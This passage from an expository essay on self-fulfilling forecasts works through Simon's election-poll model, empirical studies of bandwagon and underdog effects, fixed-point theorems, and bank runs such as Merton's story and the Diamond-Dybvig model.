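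Modigliani was proud of the connection with this later theory but did not think it described the real world. In the interview with Barnett and Solow, he said he had contributed a concept at the essence of rational expectations, "the existence of expectations that map into themselves". He did not mention the 1954 paper, but the phrase describes a fixed point. When Solow called such expectations self-validating, Modigliani preferred "internally consistent", because "self-validating" usually suggests that something happens because people expect it. Growers can't bring about any price they like by expecting it. If they all expect 40, the price is 25. A published forecast of 30 is still self-fulfilling if growers would otherwise have expected 24, because the price would then have been 33. But the forecast comes true only because 30 is the one price growers can expect and act on without proving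 the expectation wrong.

Uncertainty is another reason to think that publishing may add a major difficulty, although in a simple market uncertainty does little harm. Muth's model includes a random term for things like the effect of weather on the harvest. If a frost destroys 4 tonnes of onions after the forecaster has published a price of 30, the price will be 32, and an unusually good year will push it below 30 by a similar amount. As long as the good and bad years balance out, 30 is right on average. Perdomo interprets the guarantee in the 1954 papers as a match between the average forecast and the average outcome.

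*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's inquiry with a general model of exchange under uncertainty, and showed that the problem is harder in a whole economy. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may fail to exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. These economies must fail to meet some condition of Brouwer's theorem, which would otherwise guarantee a correct forecast. Jordan's result counts against the claim that the main difficulties are those of private forecasting. In the onion market, the weather affects the price in the same way whatever the forecaster publishes, and the theorem needs only a continuous R, but a forecaster in one of Jordan's economies may have excellent data and still have no correct forecast to publish.

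## How did Simon prove the same for elections?

In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), Simon asked whether a pollster can publish a correct election forecast when voters may read it and change their votes. Palacio-Vera considers this study less general than Grunberg and Modigliani's because Simon concentrates on polls. Elections differ from the onion market in that most people who read a poll want to know who will win, and a forecast can get the percentage wrong but the winner right.

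### The curve and the diagonal

Simon's model has three quantities: the percentage of voters who intend to vote for a candidate before the pollster publishes anything, the percentage the pollster publishes, and the percentage the candidate then gets.

Take an election between A and B in which 52% of voters intend to vote for A. If the pollster stays silent, A gets 52%, so 52 is the correct private forecast. If he publishes a forecast of P% for A, suppose that A gets

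R(P) = 52 + k(P − 50).

A's vote changes by k points for every point the forecast puts A above 50. A forecast of exactly 50 leaves the vote as it would be with no forecast.

Simon called it a *bandwagon effect* when people are more likely to vote for a candidate if they expect him to win than if they expect him to lose, and an *underdog effect* when they are less likely to. In the example, k is positive for a bandwagon effect and negative for an underdog effect. Later writers have used "bandwagon effect" more broadly. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies*, for instance, also applies it to people who adopt the most popular view of a policy.

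The proof is easiest to see on a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and A's vote on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100. The vote equals the forecast along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A's vote always lies between 0 and 100, so, as with the price of onions, the curve R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

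Simon used Brouwer's theorem, though a forecast of a single percentage doesn't require it. Either way, the proof assumes that the actual vote share changes continuously with the published forecast. This is reasonable if the electorate is large and voters differ in how big a lead it takes to sway them, but votes come in whole numbers, and critics later attacked the assumption.

In the example, the curve is a straight line that meets the diagonal at P = 50 + 2/(1 − k) for any k below 1.

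| k | Reaction | A's vote if the pollster publishes 52 | Correct public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | mild bandwagon | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| 0 | none | 52 | 52 |
| −0.2 | mild underdog | 51.6 | about 51.7 |
| −1.5 | strong underdog | 49 | 50.8 |

(With k = −1.5, the straight line can't hold for every forecast, since a forecast of 0 would give A 127% of the vote. The real curve has to flatten out before it reaches 100, but this makes no difference near 50.8.)

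The sceptic is right that the corrections never end, but in this example they shrink so quickly that they add up to a definite number. Suppose k is 0.2 and the pollster starts from 52. Publishing 52 would produce a result of 52.4, publishing 52.4 would produce 52.48, and publishing 52.48 would produce 52.496. A's lead over 50 is 2 + 0.4 + 0.08 + 0.016 and so on, which comes to 2.5.

Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, suggested that sums of this kind can often represent an infinite hierarchy of reactions. He imagined a president who predicts a sharp fall in the stock market. Some investors believe him and sell, others sell because they foresee those sales, others because they foresee the second round, and so on.

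With k = −1.5, the pollster's successive forecasts don't converge. They go from 52 to 49, then to 53.5, 46.75 and 56.9, and the error grows each time. Yet 50.8 is still a correct forecast, just as 50 was in the river road example. If he publishes it, A's vote falls by 1.2 points, from 52 to 50.8.

### Forecasting the percentage and forecasting the winner

Simon's proof shows that a correct percentage exists. It doesn't settle whether a pollster who simply prints the 52 percent he measured will name the right winner, or whether publishing a forecast changes who wins. Those questions matter at least as much to a newspaper or a candidate.

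When the pollster publishes 52, A's margin above 50 changes from 2 points to 2(1 + k). With k = 0.2 or k = −0.2, the forecast misses by 0.4 points, but A still wins. A bandwagon effect of any strength adds to the leading candidate's margin. The winner changes only if k is below −1, meaning A loses more than a point of the vote for each point of forecast lead. With k = −1.5, A gets 49 and B wins an election he would have lost without the forecast. A pollster who only wants to name the winner can therefore ignore mild reactions of either kind.

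In the strong underdog case he could publish 50.8 instead. He would then be right about the percentage and the winner, and A would win with or without the forecast.

It would be a mistake to infer that a correct forecast always leaves the winner unchanged. In the example it does so whenever k is below 1, but only because a forecast of 50 has the same effect as silence, which makes sense if voters expect a close race before they read anything. Suppose instead that they all believe A is heading for about 60%, and that k is 0.5. A forecast now matters by how far it differs from 60:

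R(P) = 52 + 0.5(P − 60).

With no forecast, candidate A gets 52% of the vote and wins, partly because some people like to vote for a winner and think he is far ahead. If the pollster publishes a forecast of 52%, these people learn that the race is close, some of them stop supporting him, and he gets 48%. The only correct forecast is 44%, but B then wins because the pollster published it. Simon's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns only whether the forecast matches the result.

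A correct percentage forecast may also exist when no correct forecast of the winner does. Suppose k = −1.5 again, but the pollster may print only a name. If he prints "A will win", readers might react as they would to a forecast of 52, and A loses with 49%. If he prints "B will win", they might react as they would to a forecast of 48, and A wins with 55%. Both forecasts are wrong and, as with Holmes's two stations, there is no option between them. A percentage forecast avoids this problem because the pollster can announce a lead so small that few people react to it.

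### Why would voters react at all?

Simon's proof holds no matter why voters react to a forecast. Later theorists tried to derive the reaction from what voters want and know, and different assumptions led them to predict opposite effects.

One group of models concerns turnout. Voting takes time and effort, and a person who cares only about the result has a reason to vote only if his vote might decide it. *On public Opinion Polls* explains that polls change voters' beliefs about how likely that is, and so change how many of them vote. According to *Bandwagons in Costly Elections*, the standard models of this kind produce an underdog effect, because supporters of the candidate who is expected to lose are more likely to vote than supporters of the favourite. The favourite's supporters are the larger group, so each of them can more easily leave the voting to others.

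Changes in turnout could produce even a k of −1.5 without anyone changing their mind about the candidates. Suppose 520 people prefer A and 480 prefer B, and 60% of each group would vote if there were no poll. A would then get 52% of the votes. A poll showing A at 52% makes some of A's supporters complacent and worries some of B's. If turnout falls to 56.4% among A's supporters and rises to 63.6% among B's, A gets 49%. Each group's turnout has changed by less than four points, but a real poll might not have that large an effect.

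If these models are right, a candidate who boasts about his poll results is making a mistake. When Walter Mondale was far behind Ronald Reagan in the 1984 presidential race, he told reporters, "Polls do not vote, people vote." Cukierman (1986), in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, took this as a sign that Mondale thought good polls would strengthen Reagan's support rather than weaken it. Cukierman tried to explain how that could happen among people who vote purely from self-interest, and offered the result as a rational explanation of Simon's bandwagon effect.

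His explanation is that voters learn from polls. They care about a candidate's policies and ability, but only some of them know how able each candidate is. Uninformed voters can't rely on what the candidates say, because each claims to be the abler one. A poll is more credible, since some of its respondents know which candidate is abler. If candidate A does well in the poll, an uninformed voter has some reason to think that A is able, and may vote for A even though B's policies suit the voter slightly better.

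But suppose A is the right-wing candidate, is no abler than B, and has 52% only because public opinion has moved to the right since the last election. The uninformed can't observe this movement directly, so they sensibly attribute part of A's lead to ability. Some of them switch to him, and he wins by more than he would have without a poll or if everyone had known the truth. Cukierman found that when opinion has hardly moved, the uninformed make the opposite error and attribute too little of an able candidate's lead to his ability.

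McKelvey and Ordeshook (1982), in *Elections with Limited Information*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion from a different assumption. In their model, uninformed voters know which candidate is further to the left, but not what the candidates' policies are. Each voter also knows how many people are to the left and right of him, so he can learn a great deal from a poll.

In a simplified version that fits the example, A is the left-wing candidate and would get 54% if everyone knew both candidates' policies. Half the electorate is informed, and 54% of that half supports A. The other half has the same spread of opinions but splits evenly for lack of information, which gives A 52% overall. A pollster then publishes the 52% figure. An uninformed voter who knows that 40% of people are to his left reasons that the leftmost 52% must support A and that he is one of them, so he votes for A. An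 uninformed voter with 60% of people to his left votes for B. Among the uninformed, A's share rises from 50% to 52%, which raises his total to 53%. If the pollster publishes a second poll showing 53%, A's total rises to 53.5%, and further polls bring it ever closer to 54%.

If the published forecast is P, A gets half of 54 plus half of P, or 52 + 0.5(P − 50). This is the rule from the beginning of the section, with k equal to the uninformed share of the electorate. Its correct public forecast is 54, so a correct forecast leads everyone to vote as they would if they knew the candidates' policies. Simon's theorem doesn't cover whether voters are better off for reading the forecast. In this model they are, but in Cukierman's a poll can mislead them even if the pollster has measured everything perfectly.

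McKelvey and Ordeshook tested the idea in two experiments, each with forty to fifty people. Two people played the candidates, choosing positions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the rest voted. The experimenters told about half of the voters where the candidates stood and told the others only which candidate was further to the left. Before each election they took two polls and announced the results. They paid each voter more the closer the winner was to that voter's preferred position. On a sample chart, a voter earned $1.28 for a winner at 70 and 90 cents for one at 48. The middle informed voter's preferred position was 75, while the middle uninformed voter's was 45 to 48, so the uninformed could not do well just by copying the informed. McKelvey and Ordeshook reported only "a moderate degree of support" for the model.

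Learning tends to make k positive, while the time and effort of voting tend to make it negative. Real elections presumably involve both, so a pollster cannot tell from theory alone even which way to adjust a forecast.

### Is an adjusted forecast a manipulated one?

If the pollster knows k, he can divide the lead over 50 that he measured by 1 − k, add the result to 50, and publish that figure. Publishing does not make his measurement errors any larger. Suppose k is −0.2 and he wrongly measures A's support as 54 instead of 52. He publishes 53.3, A gets 51.3, and he misses by 2 points. He would have missed by the same amount if he had kept his forecast private. In this respect the example supports Grunberg and Modigliani's view that the main difficulties are those of private forecasting.

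An error about k can make the adjusted forecast worse than the unadjusted one. If the pollster assumes a mild underdog effect of −0.2 when voters in fact have a mild bandwagon effect of 0.2, he publishes 51.7 and A gets 52.3. If he had published 52, he would have missed by only 0.4. All these amounts are small next to sampling error, since even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 voters has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A pollster therefore has little to gain from adjusting unless he has good evidence that voters react strongly.

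But when he does have such evidence, the adjustment looks suspicious. With k = −1.5, he measures 52 and prints 50.8, a figure he chose by calculating how it would affect its readers. Rochberg's open questions included how far forecasters should allow for the effects of their own predictions, and whether a national leader could carry out policies just by making the right prediction at the right time.

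Some of the suspicion is that publishing 50.8 instead of 52 is dishonest. The 52 is the percentage of voters who intended to vote for A before they read the forecast, and 50.8 is the percentage who will vote for A after reading it. Printing 50.8 as the share who said they supported A would be a lie, but it is a correct forecast of the result, which 52 would not be.

Durazzo and Turchick show why a pollster might choose the dishonest version. In their model, people are more likely to vote when their vote is more likely to decide the election. A pollster who favours neither candidate but wants to protect his reputation may still understate the more popular candidate's support. Publishing 50.8 instead of 52 is an adjustment in the same direction.

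An honest pollster could print both the 52 and the forecast, and label them. The forecast can still be correct even if readers react to both figures. If they react to the average of the two, for instance, the correct forecast is about 50.3.

Openness about the adjustment makes the pollster's calculation easier if voters use the poll as evidence, as in Cukierman's model. Suppose k is 0.2 for this reason, and the pollster prints 52.5. Readers who know how he adjusts his figures can work back to the 52 he measured, and they use that as evidence of A's ability. A therefore gets 52.4, not 52.5. The vote would be the same under any other scaling rule that readers knew, so the pollster can publish 52.4 without allowing for further reaction. Simon's adjustment is for readers who take the published number at face value.

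The remaining suspicion is that adjusting the figure influences the election, but publishing the unadjusted figure influences it more. Printing 52 takes 3 points from A and makes him lose, while printing 50.8 takes only 1.2 points and he still wins. Anyone who objects to pollsters influencing elections should therefore object more to the 52, even though it is the figure the pollster measured. The real danger is a pollster who knows k and wants B to win. He can make B win by publishing any figure above 51.3, and the most convenient choice is the 52 he honestly measured. A would then get 49%, and most people would put the 3-point miss down to sampling error.

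## How far do published polls move votes?

How far a pollster should adjust a forecast depends on k, the slope of the reaction function. If the slope's absolute value is below 1 everywhere, there is exactly one correct forecast.

Studies disagree about the direction of voters' reaction to polls. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) lists some that found a bandwagon effect and little sign of an underdog effect, and others that found the reverse. The paper notes that the two effects can cancel out in the totals. In its own study of about 1,000 Polish voters, people who knew less about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, while people more concerned about fairness were more likely to switch to a trailing one. A pollster needs to know only the net effect, but that may differ between elections as the mix of voters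 changes.

The name "bandwagon effect" also covers several kinds of behaviour. Suppose a poll shows A ahead of B and C, and A then gains. Some of B's supporters may have changed their minds. Others may have stayed at home because they thought B would lose. Some of C's supporters may have voted for A to stop B, because C had no chance, which is *tactical voting*. R includes all of these, but a poll can change how many people vote without changing whom they prefer.

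### Why a growing lead doesn't show a bandwagon effect

Suppose a poll in May puts A at 52% and he wins in June with 55%. The poll may not have caused the 3-point gain, since the good news that put him ahead could have reached more people by June. Similarly, if a survey finds that people who expect A to win also tend to vote for him, their support may have led them to expect his victory, because people often overestimate how popular their own opinions are.

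Sampling error can create the opposite illusion, an apparent underdog effect. If A has 52% support throughout but a poll happens to put him at 54%, he will seem to lose 2 points after its publication.

British general elections before 1918 avoid some of these problems because voting lasted a fortnight or more, and many voters knew the earlier results before they voted. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* examines eight of these elections. Most politicians stopped campaigning once voting began, and there was no centre party to attract tactical votes. On average, the bandwagon for the eventual winner peaked about halfway through and then declined. Part of the decline may be due to differences between voters, since most towns voted in the first week and country districts later.

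The paper also models voters who change their minds twice. Some voters don't know which party is more competent, so they take an early lead as evidence and move towards the leader. If the resulting swing is very large, they realize that many other voters must have been as ignorant as they were. The early lead then looks like weaker evidence, and some of them move back. If this is right, k can change during a single election.

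### Experiments with invented polls

An experimenter can avoid confusing cause and effect by choosing the published figure at random. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, did this with 234 Americans and three policies: free trade agreements, withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and public financing of elections. Participants first gave the probability that they would vote for each policy in a referendum. After some unrelated questions, they read that an average of the best polls put public support at a certain figure, which the experimenters had picked at random between 20% and 80%. They then gave their probability again.

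Increasing the published figure from 20% to 80% raised participants' support by 8.1 points on average. Dividing this by the 60-point increase gives an average slope of about 0.14.

| Policy | Change in support when the published figure rises from 20% to 80% | Average slope | Approximate 95% range for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 8.1 points | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Free trade | 13.5 points | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
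| Afghanistan | 6.3 points | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.24 |
| Public financing | 3.5 points | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |

Free trade divided people less along party lines than the other policies, and more participants started near 50% on it. People with weak opinions reacted most. For someone who began at exactly 50%, the estimated slope across the three policies was about 0.31, still well below 1.

This is the most direct estimate of k among the studies in this section, but it comes from a small sample and concerns policies rather than candidates. Participants answered right after seeing one figure, so the effect might fade by election day or grow if they saw similar polls every week.

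*The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021) also found a bandwagon effect when real money was at stake. Participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between organisations, and seeing polls increased votes for the most popular option by 7% on average. We cannot calculate a slope from this without knowing how popular participants would have expected that option to be if they had seen no poll. If they already expected it to be about as popular as it was, even a small gain could imply a steep reaction.

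Voters may react to a party's recent rise in the polls as well as to its current level. In six British survey experiments with more than 14,000 participants, the political scientist Matthew Barnfield found that people expected a party to do better if its support had recently risen to a given level than if they saw the same level with no sign of growth. This held even when the rise was well within the margin of error. The experiments measured expectations, not votes, but if votes follow expectations, the outcome depends on last month's published figure as well as this month's.

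### Voters who hear the result before they vote

A change in France's voting days created something close to an experiment. Until 2005, France's overseas territories to the west of the mainland voted on the same Sunday as the mainland. Because of the time difference, many people there could hear accurate mainland exit polls before they voted. A reform then moved their vote to Saturday. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) compared these territories with the eastern ones, which had always voted before the exit polls came out.

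Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. The larger rise in the west suggests that knowing the result had kept people at home. Morton and colleagues estimated the effect at about 11 percentage points, with a range of 6 to 18 across statistical models. They found no significant change in parliamentary elections, where the mainland results did not reveal who would win the local seat.

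This effect is probably much larger than that of an ordinary poll. The western territories had only about 1.5% of the electorate, so people could nearly always tell from the exit polls that the contest was over. A poll that puts A at 52% a week before the election leaves much more doubt about the result.

Even a large fall in turnout changes the candidates' vote shares only if it affects their supporters unequally. Suppose 52% of people prefer A, and turnout falls from 65% in both camps to 53% among A's supporters and 55% among B's. Total turnout falls by about 11 points, but A's share of the vote falls by only 0.9 points, to 51.1%.

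Morton and colleagues also looked for a bandwagon effect in the vote shares. Before the reform, each extra point of the leader's margin on the mainland went with about 1.2 extra points in the western territories. After the reform, each extra point went with a drop of about 4 points. If the exit polls caused the whole difference, their effect would be about 5 points for each point of the mainland margin, far above the slopes in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment.

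This estimate is too fragile to use. It rests on 60 observations, and those after the reform come from only two elections. The conservative Nicolas Sarkozy led both rounds in 2007, and the socialist François Hollande led both rounds in 2012 by smaller margins. If voters in the western territories liked Hollande better than Sarkozy, their votes would show the same pattern even without any reaction to exit polls. Morton and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate people who switched candidates from people who became more or less likely to vote.

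During the 2017 French presidential run-off, Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls while people were still voting. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout then fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points. A comparison with the 2022 election reduced the estimate to 1.1 points and gave some evidence of an underdog effect, which may have cut the winner's margin by up to 1 point.

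The best evidence of a large bandwagon effect comes from Brazil. In the 2018 presidential election, problems with new fingerprint-checking equipment delayed voting, so some people voted after officials had begun to announce the count. Araújo and Gatto (2022), in *Casting Ballots When Knowing Results*, used these delays to study how the news changed votes. Support for the predicted loser fell by about 12 points, and the predicted winner gained. The change appeared only where people were still voting after the announcements began, and waiting in a queue did not explain it. Because a run-off has only two candidates, the researchers could also separate voters who changed their minds from those who were voting tactically.

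If k is at most 1, the announced figures must have differed by at least 12 points from what these voters had expected. A surprise that large is possible, but a slope above 1 is a serious possibility too. However, an official count is much more convincing than a poll, and R describes the whole electorate. If only one voter in twenty hears the count in time, a 12-point shift among them changes the national result by 0.6 points.

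Evidence from India suggests the opposite. Indian states banned the publication of polls at different times, and Lammers and colleagues describe a study that used these differences in timing. It found that trailing parties had more support where people could see polls.

### Do probability forecasts keep people at home?

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning. A forecast of a candidate's chance of winning can look far more decisive than a forecast of vote shares. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans forecasts for an imaginary Senate race. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5% on average. Those who read instead that she had an 87% chance of winning, the equivalent probability in the experiment, expected her to get 64.6%.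 Some people confused the two measures. Among those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within a point of it.

In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game for five rounds. They started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved their team's chances. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly generated forecast. Compared with even odds, participation was 3.4 points lower when the forecast probability was 20 points away and 6.9 points lower when it was 40 points away.

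Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of forecast vote shares on voting, but this doesn't show that there is none. They estimated that voting fell by 0.13 points for each point of vote share away from 50, not much less than the 0.17 for each point of probability. The vote-share estimate was much less certain because the shares ranged only from 40% to 60%.

Suppose A has 55% support and everyone reads that he has an 87% chance of winning. Judging by the game, this lowers turnout by about 6.3 points. If 60% of people would otherwise vote and only A's supporters react, his share falls by 2.8 points, to 52.2%. The forecast is equivalent to a vote share 5 points above an even split, so the slope k for probability forecasts is about −0.55. This is close to a worst case because it assumes that only one side reacts. If both sides reacted equally, k would be 0, and the researchers found no evidence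 that the game's forecasts affected leading and trailing teams differently.

Whether such forecasts made Clinton lose the election is harder to establish. In a national survey, more than 30% of Democrats expected her to win comfortably, and over the years people who expected a clear winner were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. If 30% of one side's supporters became 2.5% less likely to vote, the margin in an even race would shift by nearly 0.4 points. That is more than the 0.2 points by which Clinton lost Michigan, but less than the 0.7 by which she lost Pennsylvania. But the calculation assumes that confidence keeps people at home and that forecasts caused all of the confidence, and the survey doesn't establish either assumption.

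A mistake by the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight in 2018 is clearer evidence that forecasts change beliefs. On the night of the congressional elections, its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House because it misread partial counts. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50% too. Traders may have been reacting to the same early counts, but the timing suggests that they followed the forecast. However, traders can act on a forecast in seconds, while voters have to go to a polling station, so we can learn little about k from this episode.

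### Is the slope below 1 everywhere?

For a published vote share in a two-candidate race, k is probably well below 1 in size. With Rothschild and Malhotra's average slope of 0.14, a pollster who measures A at 52% should publish about 52.3%. Even with a slope of 0.37, the top of the range for free trade, the correct forecast would be about 53.2%.

But the slope could be much steeper than average over part of the range. Perhaps people care mainly about whether a candidate has a majority, and hardly distinguish 60% from 80%. If the entire 8.1-point effect occurred as the published figure rose from 45% to 55%, the slope there would be about 0.8. For free trade alone, it would be 1.35. Rothschild and Malhotra fitted straight lines to their results, so their estimates cannot rule this out.

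More than one forecast could be correct only if votes reacted steeply in the same direction as the forecast. An underdog effect moves votes in the opposite direction, so even a steep one would not create several correct forecasts, just as the onion market has only one. Low turnout among a favourite's overconfident supporters also moves votes against the forecast, so it is not a reason to expect several.

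Tactical voting is more likely to produce a steep reaction. Suppose A has 40% support, B and C have 30% each, and supporters of both B and C rank A last. If a poll puts B on 31% and C on 29%, a third of C's supporters might switch to B, who then gets 40%. If it puts B on 29% and C on 31%, a third of B's supporters might switch to C, leaving B with 20%. A 2-point change in B's published figure would then change B's vote by 20 points, an average slope of 10. Rothschild and Malhotra's participants could only support or oppose each policy, so we can't infer from the small slopes they measured how steep the reaction would be in a race like this.

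## Why can several different forecasts all be correct?

The race with tactical voting, in which B and C start with 30% each, can have three correct forecasts. Suppose that whichever of the two is behind in the published poll loses a third of their supporters to the other, however large the lead. A forecast of 40% for B and 20% for C would then be correct, and so would a forecast of 20% for B and 40% for C. A forecast of 30% for each would also be correct, since nobody would have a reason to switch. By choosing which of these forecasts to publish, the pollster decides whether B or C comes last.

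This is consistent with the 1954 proofs, which guarantee at least one correct forecast but don't rule out others. Whether there is exactly one depends on how steep the reaction function is.

### When is there only one?

Suppose P and Q are two different correct forecasts. Publishing P leads to P and publishing Q leads to Q, so changing the forecast from P to Q changes the outcome by the same amount. The average slope of R between them is therefore 1. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, there cannot be two correct forecasts. Negative slopes are always below 1, however steep they are, which is why the onion market and the strong underdog effect each had only one correct forecast.

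For several numbers at once, this argument is not enough, but a theorem of the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach can help. It concerns *contractions*, which are functions that bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. R is a contraction if there is some number c below 1 such that, for all forecasts P and Q,

|R(P) − R(Q)| ≤ c |P − Q|,

where the bars stand for distance. *Banach's fixed-point theorem* guarantees that a contraction from a closed set to itself has exactly one fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use Brouwer's theorem to show that a correct probability forecast exists and Banach's to show when it is the only one.

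The proof of Banach's theorem starts with any forecast, replaces it with the outcome it would lead to, and repeats. Each step is at most c times as long as the one before, so the forecasts converge to a limit, which is a fixed point. There can't be a second fixed point, because R would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both where they were. In the onion market, c is 0.5. Starting from 33, the forecasts go to 28.5, 30.75 and 29.625, each half as far from 30 as the last. In the market for wheat and barley, c is 0.75, so the only correct pair of prices is 30 and 20.

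The number c has to be below 1, because when it is exactly 1 there may be no correct forecast or infinitely many. At the auction where bidders always pay 1 more than the estimate, c is 1 and no estimate is correct. But c is also 1 if a radio presenter predicts when a crowd will gather in the main square on New Year's Eve and people who want company come at whatever time he names. Any time he names will then be correct.

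When the forecast is a single percentage, each point where the curve in Simon's graph crosses the diagonal is a correct forecast. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If it crosses to below the diagonal and then back above it, its slope at the second crossing must be above 1, and it must meet the diagonal a third time to end on or below it. An S-shaped curve can easily do this, and the number of crossings is normally odd.

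### Merton's bank

The best-known example of two correct forecasts, Merton's fictional bank run, is older than the 1954 proofs. In his story, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing and could turn a large part of its assets into cash quickly. But a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queues grow until the bank fails, because even a sound bank cannot pay everybody at once.

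Merton stipulates that the bank would have survived for many years without the rumour. If a trusted newspaper had printed on Wednesday morning that the bank would stay open, that forecast would have been right. The rumour that the bank would fail was also right, and the bank's condition was the same in both cases.

Biggs notes that Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, where both outcomes occurred. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were shut out of unions and many jobs took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton reports that this strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers. Other things may have changed in those industries, but the history suggests that whether unions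 expected Black workers to break strikes or not, acting on that expectation could have made it come true.

### A bank with a hundred depositors

A small calculation shows how two different forecasts about a bank can both be correct. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1, and the bank has lent it all out. The bank will get $1.20 per dollar lent if it waits for repayment, but only 80 cents if it sells the loans today. Each depositor can withdraw $1 today or wait and take an equal share of what is left at the end.

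To pay out $1 today, the bank has to sell $1.25 of loans. If n people withdraw, it keeps 100 − 1.25n dollars of loans, which bring in 120 − 1.5n dollars, and 100 − n people share this. Waiting therefore pays at least $1 if

120 − 1.5n ≥ 100 − n,

which means that n is 40 or less.

| Depositors who withdraw today | Loans the bank must sell | What each of the others gets by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1.20 |
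| 20 | $25 | about $1.13 |
| 40 | $50 | $1.00 |
| 60 | $75 | $0.75 |
| 80 | $100 | nothing |

If a trusted forecaster publishes that nobody will withdraw, each depositor expects $1.20 for waiting, so nobody withdraws. If he publishes that all 100 will withdraw, each depositor expects nothing for waiting and an 80% chance of getting his dollar back by joining the queue, so all 100 withdraw. Both forecasts are correct. No other forecast is, because a forecast of 40 or fewer leads to no withdrawals (if depositors who would do equally well either way wait), and a forecast of more than 40 leads to 100.

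This R jumps from 0 to 100 when the forecast passes 40, so it isn't continuous and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. There are still two correct forecasts. Continuity helps guarantee that a correct forecast exists, but it isn't necessary for one to exist.

Real depositors differ in how nervous they are. In Palacio-Vera's model, each person has his own critical value, the share of others choosing one action that leaves him indifferent between the two. Suppose the most nervous depositor withdraws if he expects more than 20 withdrawals, the calmest only if he expects more than 70, and the rest are spread evenly between them. A forecast of P between 20 and 70 then leads to 2(P − 20) withdrawals. R is now continuous, and there is a third correct forecast at 40, which leads to exactly 40 withdrawals.

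The forecast of 40 is as correct as the others, but a forecaster who misses it slightly and keeps correcting himself moves further away from it. If he publishes 41, then 42 people withdraw. If he corrects his forecast to 42, then 44 withdraw, and further corrections take him to 48, 56, 72 and 100. Starting from 39, he goes to 38, 36, 32, 24, 8 and 0. The error doubles at every step except the last because the slope of R at 40 is 2.

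A fixed point is *stable* if repeated rounds of forecasting and reaction lead back to it after a small error. Each round multiplies a small error by roughly the slope, so a fixed point is stable if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and *unstable* if it is above 1 or below −1. A fixed point can be unstable even if it is the only one. With the strong underdog effect, for example, the pollster's corrections moved further and further from 50.8.

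### Why build a bank that a rumour can destroy?

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that a bank's weakness comes from the service it provides. People don't know when they will need their money, while many investments pay well only if left alone. In *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, Diamond (2007) explains the model with 100 people who each have $1 to invest. Each $1 invested returns $1 if withdrawn after one period and $2 after two. Exactly 25 people will need their money after one period, but nobody knows in advance which 25.

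Someone who invests $1 alone gets $1 back if he needs the money early and $2 if he doesn't. A bank can instead offer $1.28 early or about $1.81 late. If 100 people deposit $1 each and 25 withdraw early, the bank pays them $32 and keeps $68 invested, which becomes $136 for the other 75. The average payment is $1.68, compared with $1.75 for people investing alone, but cautious people prefer the bank because they lose less if they need the money early.

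But the bank has now promised $1.28 to anyone who asks, out of assets worth only $1 each if it sells them early. If depositors expect more than 56.25% of the others to withdraw, those who could wait do better by withdrawing too. If 79 people withdraw, the bank owes them more than it has. If the bank promised only $1 for early withdrawal, there would be no reason to run, but people would do just as well without the bank.

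Diamond defines an equilibrium in this model as a forecast of withdrawals that equals the actual number once everybody acts on it, which is the condition R(P) = P. The correct forecasts are 25 and 100. A forecast of 99 isn't quite correct, because all 100 people would withdraw if they believed it. Both correct forecasts are stable. If people expect 27 withdrawals, only the 25 who need their money withdraw, and if they expect 97, everybody does.

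Diamond and Dybvig thought that almost anything could start a run if everybody saw it, including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "a negative government forecast" or even sunspots. Diamond adds that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could start a run even if many depositors knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect the story to make others withdraw. A forecaster can therefore cause a run without convincing most people that anything is wrong with the bank.

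Changing R can remove the bad forecast from the list of correct ones. Suppose the bank with $1.20 loans announces that it will stop paying after 30 withdrawals. Even if 30 people withdraw, the other 70 later share $75, about $1.07 each. Waiting is then better than withdrawing whatever other people do, so nobody withdraws, regardless of the forecast. A government guarantee of $1.20 to everybody who waits has the same effect, and it costs nothing as long as people trust it.

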